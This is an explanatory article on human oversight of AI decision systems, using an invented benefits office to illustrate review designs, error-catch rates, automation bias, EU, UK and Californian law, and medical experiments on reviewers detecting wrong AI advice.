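# Human oversight of AI decisions: reviewing each decision, checking samples, and why review weakens as models grow complex

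## What human oversight of an AI decision is

Human oversight of an AI decision means that one or more people supervise a computer system that makes or recommends decisions, and have the power to change what the system does or what happens as a result. Public bodies and companies use such systems to assess social benefit claims, approve credit, suggest diagnoses and sort job applications. When a mistake could do serious harm, they often include a person in the process to catch it.

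Human oversight of an AI decision includes the power to change what happens. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that someone who can only observe cannot prevent a harm they see coming, and neither can someone whose stop button does not work or whose objections the organisation ignores by default. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign to somebody. Its purpose is to make harm less likely and less severe, and they judge it by how far it does so. Neither definition assumes that the person does the task better than the machine. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often bring in AI to improve on human experts and then appoint those experts to supervise it.

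An invented benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month. An AI system reads each claim and the claimant's income records, then recommends whether to grant the claim. A member of the office's staff is the reviewer, meaning the person who checks an AI recommendation or decision and may change it. The AI error rate, which is the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong before anybody reviews them, is 2%. So 200 recommendations are wrong each month, and nobody knows in advance which ones. They include refusals for people who qualify and payments to people who do not. The example assumes that every claim has a right answer under the rules, and that a careful officer with enough time could usually work it out.

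### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents use three terms for the person's position: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), drafted by an expert group, list all three as ways to achieve proper oversight. The first two have also long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons. Writers have used the terms so loosely that Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the loop metaphor with a causal question: would the process still produce a decision if the person did nothing?

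With a human in the loop, an AI's decision takes effect only after a person approves it. Baum and Laux call the person's position a gate. One of their cases is a judge who receives a computer's score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime. The score alone does not grant parole or set a sentence, because the judge must do that.

A human on the loop watches a process that runs by itself, and can step in. Baum and Laux call this a switch. For example, an operator who monitors warehouse robots through a dashboard and camera feeds is on the loop, because the robots keep picking items without the operator's input.

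If the reviewer in the benefits office is off sick, claims pile up when the reviewer's role is in the loop, but the letters go out anyway when it is on the loop. A well-known scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring steps. On one step the computer acts if the person approves, and on the next it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux object that this hides a difference in kind, which seems right, since on the second step the computer acts even if the person never responds.

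A human in command decides whether to use the AI system, sets the limits within which it may work, and reviews its overall results. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the legal newsletter *In Principle*, gives the example of a system that decides employees' pay rises. The person in command checks only that the overall results meet a set level of parity, and nobody examines individual rises.

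This last term is the least settled of the three. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, apply it to a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. By Baum and Laux's test, that researcher is probably in the loop. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use "over the loop" for the person who sets objectives and reviews totals. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also uses "human out of the loop" for a system that works without direct human input or intervention. Because usage varies, asking what a person can do, and when, is safer than relying on the label.

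The arrangements also fail in different ways. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, approving each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and reviewers with heavy caseloads start approving decisions without properly checking them. Watching keeps the process fast but depends on attention, which fades. Reviewing totals can cover any number of decisions, but it finds harm to an individual late.

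### Deciding and recommending

An AI system makes a decision when its output takes effect unless somebody intervenes, and a recommendation when a person has to adopt the output before it takes effect. Darapaneni and colleagues divide the process further, into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the benefits office, the system might estimate that a claimant's income is above the limit (prediction) and propose refusing the claim (recommendation). An officer then refuses it (decision), and the office sends the letter and pays nothing (execution).

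When an AI only recommends, a person formally makes the decision, but how much that matters depends on what the person does with the recommendation. Suppose the officer accepts all 10,000 recommendations. Every claimant then gets the outcome the AI proposed, including the 200 for whom it was wrong. The approval step adds a signature and some delay, but the office would have sent the same letters without it.

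If the officer signed without examining the claims, this was token review. Baum and Laux hold that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, agrees. It argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. Some writers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS adds that a recommendation already contains smaller choices. Before the officer sees anything, the system has determined which data are relevant to the claim and drawn inferences from them.

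The EDPS gives the example of police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a program called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool to classify suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the program. The EDPS concludes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and arrange its oversight accordingly.

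That is a sensible precaution, but frequent agreement with the AI is weak evidence that a reviewer is checking its decisions. A reviewer who examined every claim in the benefits office with perfect judgement would still agree with the AI 98 times in 100, because the AI is right that often. A reviewer who signed off on every decision without reading it would differ only in the other two cases. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems "effectively", so having a person present is not enough.

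### Reviewing each decision or checking a sample

An organisation can organise human review in two main ways. In per-decision review, a named person examines every decision before it takes effect and is accountable for it. In a sample check, people periodically examine a selection of decisions, usually after they have taken effect. The benefits office could have an officer examine and sign each of the 10,000 claims, or have a small team draw a few hundred of last month's claims and reassess them from the case documents.

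An organisation reviews each AI decision to get it right and to make a person answerable for it. It checks samples of decisions to learn how the system performs as a whole.

Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between real-time oversight, which acts on single outputs, and systemic oversight, which acts on the system or on how people use it. In their radiology examples, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is doing real-time oversight. A designer who watches for a slow decline in the model's performance over many cases, and eventually retrains it, is doing systemic oversight. Another example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologist overrides a wrong finding because it endangers the patient, while a clinical safety officer studies the pattern of false positives and false negatives. A committee may then limit the tool to certain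 groups of patients, and the clinical lead may suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. A pattern of errors might justify such large steps, but one bad scan seldom would. The roles can overlap, since the radiologist who overrides a finding can also report that such findings keep turning up.

A sample check can do less once decisions have taken effect, however much time has passed. Baum and Laux observe that periodic review after the event changes the system's future behaviour but not the decision already made. If the benefits office wrongly refuses a claimant in March and its team finds the fault in April, the office can repair the system for later claimants and reopen the claims in the sample. The check does not help a claimant whose file was not sampled unless the office goes back through the old cases. If the office holds a day's letters until a team has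 reviewed the batch, the team can still stop a wrong one, and Baum and Laux class this with live monitoring.

Some faults, however, are hard to see in any single case. Gaube and colleagues mention fairness between groups, which an organisation has to monitor across many decisions. An officer who reviews claims one at a time may find each refusal defensible and never notice that the AI refuses one group of claimants more often than another in the same circumstances.

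### Right and wrong, accepted and challenged

However the office organises its reviews, each has four possible outcomes, because the AI's recommendation is either right or wrong and the reviewer either accepts or challenges it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** (9,800 claims a month) | A correct recommendation stands | False alarm: the reviewer objects to a correct recommendation |
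| **AI is wrong** (200 claims a month) | Missed error: a wrong recommendation stands | Catch: the reviewer notices the error and corrects it |

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer notices and corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that a reviewer wrongly challenges. In the benefits office, the catch rate is a share of 200 claims and the false-alarm rate is a share of 9,800, so the same percentage represents very different numbers of people. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting incorrect AI advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

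Neither rate means much without the other. An officer could reach a catch rate of 100% by challenging every recommendation, or a false-alarm rate of zero by accepting every one, without telling good recommendations from bad ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore concludes that tests of people's use of AI must measure both how well they catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

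A little algebra shows how the rates combine. Write *e* for the AI error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, and suppose that every false alarm turns a right decision into a wrong one. After review, the share of decisions that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the correct recommendations the reviewer changed to wrong ones. Without review, the share of wrong decisions would be *e*, so review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, that is, if reviewers correct more decisions than they make wrong. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. They may not be, since a refusal that leaves a family unable to pay rent does more harm than a small overpayment. The calculation also leaves out what a reviewer may do besides accept or change a recommendation,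 such as asking the claimant for another document.

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Catches and false alarms both produce overrides, so the number of overrides does not show whether reviewers are improving decisions. An override of a wrong recommendation is not always a catch. If the AI proposes the wrong weekly payment and the officer substitutes another wrong figure, the claimant still receives the wrong amount.

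Reviewers miss errors for more than one reason. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues, in which the person gathers signs of a problem until there is enough evidence to act. Even a diligent officer will miss a mistake if the file holds no sign of it. Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it more briefly as over-reliance on automated recommendations. Psychologists studied it in aviation and healthcare well before the current generation of AI.

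*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on bias in hiring, quotes in full the older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the system fails to flag a problem and the person therefore misses it. For example, the benefits AI overlooks a missing payslip and the officer does not look for one. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction, as when the AI wrongly proposes refusal and the officer refuses.

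*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak from strong automation bias by what the person knew. In the weak form, the officer never opens the income record that contradicts the AI, although it is one click away. In the strong form, the officer has read the record and follows the AI anyway. The article links the weak form, which resembles complacency, to negligence. A reminder to open the record might help with the weak form, but it would do little for an officer who has already read it and still defers. That officer may feel unqualified to contradict the system or fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct, which are both reasons the EDPS gives for operators' reluctance to override.

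## What counts as meaningful review in law and guidance

The laws that apply to a decision can depend on whether a person took a real part in it. Under European data protection law, for example, an organisation needs a special legal ground to refuse someone a loan or a benefit by computer alone, but not if an employee properly considers the case. Lawmakers and regulators have therefore had to decide what a reviewer must do. Some of their rules apply to each decision, and others to the system as a whole.

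### EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a benefit does. The right has three exceptions: the person explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

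The benefits office could comply with Article 22 in two ways. It could have an officer take a meaningful part in all 10,000 decisions, so that the article does not apply to them. Or it could let the AI decide under a law that permits this, with that law's safeguards. Article 22 is about individual decisions, so checking a sample does not satisfy it, because nobody has taken part in the decisions outside the sample.

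Token review does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. Joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide for organisations that the authority put out for consultation, adds that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether facts beyond the algorithm's own data matter.

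An organisation must also be able to show that its review is meaningful. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, uses automated tools to select cases for attention. The Dutch regulator was concerned that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate it. The regulator also criticised the lack of regular checks for discrimination, which is a fault in supervising the system rather than in reviewing individual cases.

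In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA declined to disclose the weights, calling them a trade secret, and argued that only the lenders made decisions. The Court reasoned that, on that view, neither company would owe the applicant the protection of Article 22, because the agency would not be the decision-maker and the lender would not have the information to explain the score.

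The Court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, which might suggest measuring reliance by how often people follow the system. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reports that European and British regulators treat very frequent agreement as a sign that the decisions are really automated. He objects that if a system needs frequent overrides, the agency should repair it or stop using it. A quota of disagreements would be harmful in the benefits office, where even a perfect reviewer would seldom disagree with the AI. Recording which documents the officer opened and why the officer agreed would be better.

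### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, by contrast, regulates systems it classes as high-risk, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its Annex III lists many high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so it would cover the benefits office's system.

Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

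- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation
- halt it safely, for instance with a stop button.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor how the system operates and suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk.

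Both articles require people to supervise the system and to be able to intervene in individual cases, but not to examine every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. An officer in the benefits office could therefore satisfy the AI Act while examining only some claims, although the GDPR would still apply to the rest.

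Sterz and colleagues find the list in Article 14 uneven, because it includes both a specific requirement for a stop button and a vague one for an understanding of the system's limits. They also point out that the list mentions the system's output but not its input. That is a serious gap for an office that works from documents. If the AI has read last year's payslip instead of this year's, its recommendation may look reasonable to an officer who checks only the reasoning.

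These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for the Annex III uses in August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. If the benefits office installed its system this year and made no significant design changes, it could wait until August 2030 to comply.

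The amending regulation leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakens the duty on AI literacy. Under the new Article 4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system to be competent and trained.

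### The United Kingdom and California

When the UK left the EU, it kept its own version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with four articles, 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

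Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into statute a test that EU law leaves to guidelines. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The article does not otherwise define "meaningful". Article 22D lets a minister specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement, subject to Parliament's approval.

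Organisations in the UK may now make most significant decisions by solely automated means if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A human therefore has to review a decision only when the person affected asks. Article 22B is stricter about sensitive data, such as health records. A solely automated decision that uses such data needs either explicit consent or a combination of other legal grounds, including a substantial public interest. A benefits office could thus automate claims that depend only on income more easily than disability claims with medical evidence.

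A review done on request can also be an empty formality. Under the UK's parallel rules for law enforcement, headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), whether a reviewer's involvement is meaningful depends partly on how far the new decision again relies on profiling. An officer who answered an appeal by looking up the same risk score would probably fail that test.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector innovation body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that under UK law, human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also a compliance task in itself. Decisions not covered by the rules on solely automated decisions may still need human review under wider data protection law or the rules for public bodies.

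California has the most concrete definition among these regimes. In September 2025, the state's privacy agency finalised regulations for businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. A business avoids that category only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must give notice and explain its use of the technology on request. It must also let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as the one for businesses that offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

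Like the GDPR, the Californian rules are mainly about individual decisions, although they also require businesses to assess the risks of using the technology. They do not cover public bodies, such as a state benefits office. Still, their definition is easier to apply in daily work than a word like "meaningful", because a manager can check whether a reviewer opened the relevant documents.

### What a reviewer needs

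These laws say little about how to make a review work, and researchers and regulators have tried to fill the gap. Sterz and colleagues conclude that a reviewer is effective only with all four of the following:

- *causal power*, the ability to change the system or the effects of its output
- *epistemic access*, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what to do about it
- *self-control*, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out
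- *fitting intentions*, a real wish to do the job that oversight is for.

They argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They don't list competence and time separately because these affect the other conditions. An untrained or hurried reviewer will not learn what they need to know. The EDPS adopts much the same four conditions but stresses that the organisation, not the individual reviewer, has to create them.

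An officer in the benefits office has power over the outcome only if the software lets them enter a different decision and managers accept it when they do. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help each person received. Advisers could override the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited it. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told advisers that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Advisers seldom overrode the algorithm. The benefits office could accidentally discourage overrides too if it required a written justification for each override but not for each agreement.

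The officer also needs the facts, including some that the AI does not have. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an algorithm that treats an unusually large sum as a sign of fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma. In another example, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. A reviewer might recognise either problem quickly, or might have to contact the person. The benefits officer should therefore see the original payslips and be able to telephone the claimant. But data protection law limits what an office may collect, and people can find further questions intrusive.

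Competent reviewers understand both the benefit rules and the AI system. The Dutch authority suggests checking whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, and whether they know which factors it uses and how often it is wrong. If no one person has both kinds of knowledge, as may happen in medicine, a team can share the work. The authority also cites an Austrian court ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

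Time is the easiest condition for the benefits office to check, because the check is simple arithmetic. An officer who works 21 seven-hour days a month has 147 hours, or about 53 seconds for each of 10,000 claims. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the office needs about 17 officers who do nothing else. No regulator sets a minimum, because the time needed depends on the decision. The EDPS observes that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether it shows an offence. The Dutch authority recommends measuring how long reviewers need before the system goes live. Even with enough time, the officer has to stay attentive, and Sterz and colleagues warn that a job can be too dull for someone with normal self-control to do so.

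The officer's intentions depend heavily on what the office rewards. From 2016 to 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices where the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under policies and targets that favoured volume over accuracy. The EDPS considers that staff had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the system, but that management had set them a different goal. A benefits officer whose bonus depends on how many claims they clear is in a similar position.

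Sterz and colleagues note that the AI Act contains little about intentions because it regulates what people do. A law can hardly require an officer to care about claimants, but it could prohibit targets that penalize careful review. An office can also drop such targets without a law requiring it.

The conditions are a sensible checklist for finding out why a review is failing, but an officer who meets all of them may still miss most errors. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors reviewers catch, and the results so far are mixed.

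### Reasons for having a person there

Human review is usually meant to reduce errors. Whether it does depends on the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, both of which an organisation can measure. But people also want human review for reasons that those rates do not capture.

One purpose of review is accountability, meaning an obligation to explain and justify what one has done. Suppose that the benefits officers correct some wrong recommendations but spoil an equal number of right ones, so that 200 decisions a month are still wrong. Even so, a claimant can go to an official who considered the claim, has to give reasons for refusing it, and can change the decision if the reasons turn out to be bad. This only works if the officer really had the power to decide, and wasn't just there to take the blame.

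Another is attention to individual circumstances. Green describes how judges, teachers, social workers and others who apply public policy to particular people face a dilemma, because they must treat everyone alike and also respond to what is unusual about each case. Algorithms are consistent, but they follow rules fixed in advance and cannot adapt to a situation nobody foresaw.

Some claims in the benefits example may have no single right answer. Suppose the rules allow a late claim if the claimant had a good reason, and someone missed the deadline while nursing a dying parent. Two careful officers might disagree about whether that reason is good enough. Without a right answer, errors can't be counted, so a catch rate would be meaningless. The officer contributes a judgement that takes the claimant's situation seriously, which can be valuable even if the officer is no better than the AI at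 adding up income.

With this freedom, officers may be more generous to claimants who resemble them, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority acknowledges that human bias is sometimes a reason to prefer an algorithm. An office could reasonably decide to use human judgement for late claims and hardship payments, and as little as possible for arithmetic.

### The objection that oversight rules protect nobody

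Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another 14 require that people keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be meaningful.

In his view, all three approaches assume that people can oversee algorithms well, but most of the research suggests that they cannot. He concludes that an ineffective safeguard still reassures the public, and so helps governments adopt systems they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. Austria's public employment service, for instance, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When the public raised concerns, the service described it as only a second opinion, subject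 to human review.

Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a program that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider the program's scores when sentencing, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences, and that there is no point in using them if they never do. The court could answer that a score may inform a judgement without settling it, but judges cannot easily tell which has happened in their own reasoning, and the court gave them no method for telling.

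Better review would not remove every objection to a system. If the system's purpose is unjust, accurate decisions may make it worse, and effective review would make the system harder to argue against. Green puts police use of facial recognition in this category.

Green would still allow people to oversee algorithms, but agencies would have to show that the oversight works before relying on it. An agency would first write a report explaining why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the report would have to include evidence that they can do so effectively. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with members of the public to find the main problems, then experiments with the professionals who would use the system, and continued monitoring after launch. The agency would have to publish the report and obtain approval through a democratic process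 before using the algorithm. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

The benefits office could run such a test by giving its officers old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows. If the officers wrongly changed 1% of the correct recommendations, they would add 98 errors a month, so they would have to catch more than 49% of the 200 existing errors for review to reduce the total. Without such a test, the office would not know whether review was preventing more errors than it caused.

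Green's proposal might also lead the office to use fewer reviewers. He would let the algorithm do most of the deciding when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy enough for the stakes, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. Simple income checks might meet these conditions. He would have people make decisions that need a lot of discretion, which might include hardship payments, and use an algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps them.

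Sterz and colleagues share some of these worries but warn against rejecting human oversight altogether. They cite cases in which people identified a system's errors, and they think critics should first settle what effective oversight is. This is a fair point about research, but an agency still needs to show that its own reviewers are effective.

Another argument for human review is that it gives people a way to contest a decision, even when it does little to prevent errors. The GDPR and the UK's Article 22C both treat human intervention partly as a remedy for the person affected. A wrongly refused claimant can bring a missing payslip to a reviewer with the power to reopen the case, so the reviewer doesn't have to search 10,000 files for the error. This is a good argument for review on request, but a weaker one for having an officer sign every decision in advance, unless the officer's recorded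 reasons give the claimant something to dispute.

Green doubts that review on request achieves much. It requires people to act after the decision has harmed them, many lack the knowledge or means to do so, and the process can be slow. The benefits office would also hear about only some of its mistakes. A family that has lost its rent money has reason to complain, but a claimant who is overpaid may not notice until the office demands the money back.

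## How often reviewers catch a wrong AI recommendation

If complaints reveal only some mistakes, reviewers have to find the rest. Researchers test how well people do this by giving them cases with known answers and advice that is sometimes wrong. Most experiments come from medicine, and the results vary a lot with the task, the reviewer's experience and the kind of mistake.

### An AI that gets worse

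In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people: 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had scored 96% in validation tests, but then made it less accurate as the study went on. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

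Participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they contradicted it. They therefore caught 58% of its wrong recommendations, compared with the roughly 50% they would have caught by guessing at random.

Half the participants classified each recording both before and after seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of their first answers did not fall significantly, so harder recordings do not explain the decline. People gave up answers they had first got right. Their confidence in their first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and the researchers suspect that the advertised 96% made them doubt themselves instead of the system.

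After the experiment, only six of the 48 people (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% reported the decline. Few real systems would go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline would probably be harder to notice. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra clue that something was broken, so they cannot separate the effect of that mismatch from that of the wrong advice.

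Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a program that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. These failures had gone unnoticed in the hospitals, where doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and couldn't see how the program performed overall.

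A benefits officer would have the same difficulty. An officer who spends 15 minutes on each claim reviews 28 a day. If the AI error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the officer would see about one wrong recommendation a day instead of one every two days, and would notice the change only if they caught most of these errors.

### Two standards for success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The first requires the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the second requires them to do no worse than the person alone.

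The heart-sound participants never outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people in the same block. In the first block they were right 81% of the time and the AI was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. In the later blocks they did better than the failing AI but worse than people who judged the sounds without it.

Which standard an organisation should use depends on what it would do otherwise. If the benefits office would let the AI decide alone, it should compare the accuracy of reviewed decisions with that of the AI alone. If officers would decide without any AI, it should compare it with that of officers working alone. Suppose that officers alone get 95% of claims right, the AI alone gets 98% right, and reviewed decisions are 97% right. Reviewed decisions are then more accurate than the officers' own but less accurate than the AI's.

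Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors a set of difficult written cases and let some of them consult GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who could consult it gained little of that advantage, and the trial did not establish why.

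*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) for tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as an officer does when granting or refusing a claim.

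When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding people made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments in which the AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People who identified birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest the results differed because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

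If that is right, and an office's AI is already 98% accurate, an officer who makes more mistakes than the AI on routine income claims will struggle to recognise the few it gets wrong. The officer may do much better on claims that involve unusual family circumstances, where the AI is weaker.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed trials of clinicians who worked with language models and found that the combination did not always beat the model alone. But AI support can still improve on human review alone. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and did 44% less reading. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so we cannot tell whether radiologists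 with AI did better than the AI would have by itself.

### Catch rates in medicine

An overall accuracy score mixes cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong. To measure how often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation, researchers have to look at the second group separately.

The landmark experiment dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists graded these shares of the mammograms correctly:

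| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The catch rate, shown in the last column, more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced radiologists missed over half of the errors. The experiment compares right advice with wrong advice, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have done without advice.

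A smaller study in Sánchez's review does make that comparison, for cancers that an AI missed. Ten readers from the breast-screening service of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The readers apparently took the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was there. A benefits officer could make the same error of omission when an AI raises no concern about a claim.

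Wrong AI advice sometimes has no effect on experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened blood vessels. Of the scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when they worked without the AI and only 23% when they worked with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. This is encouraging, but each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

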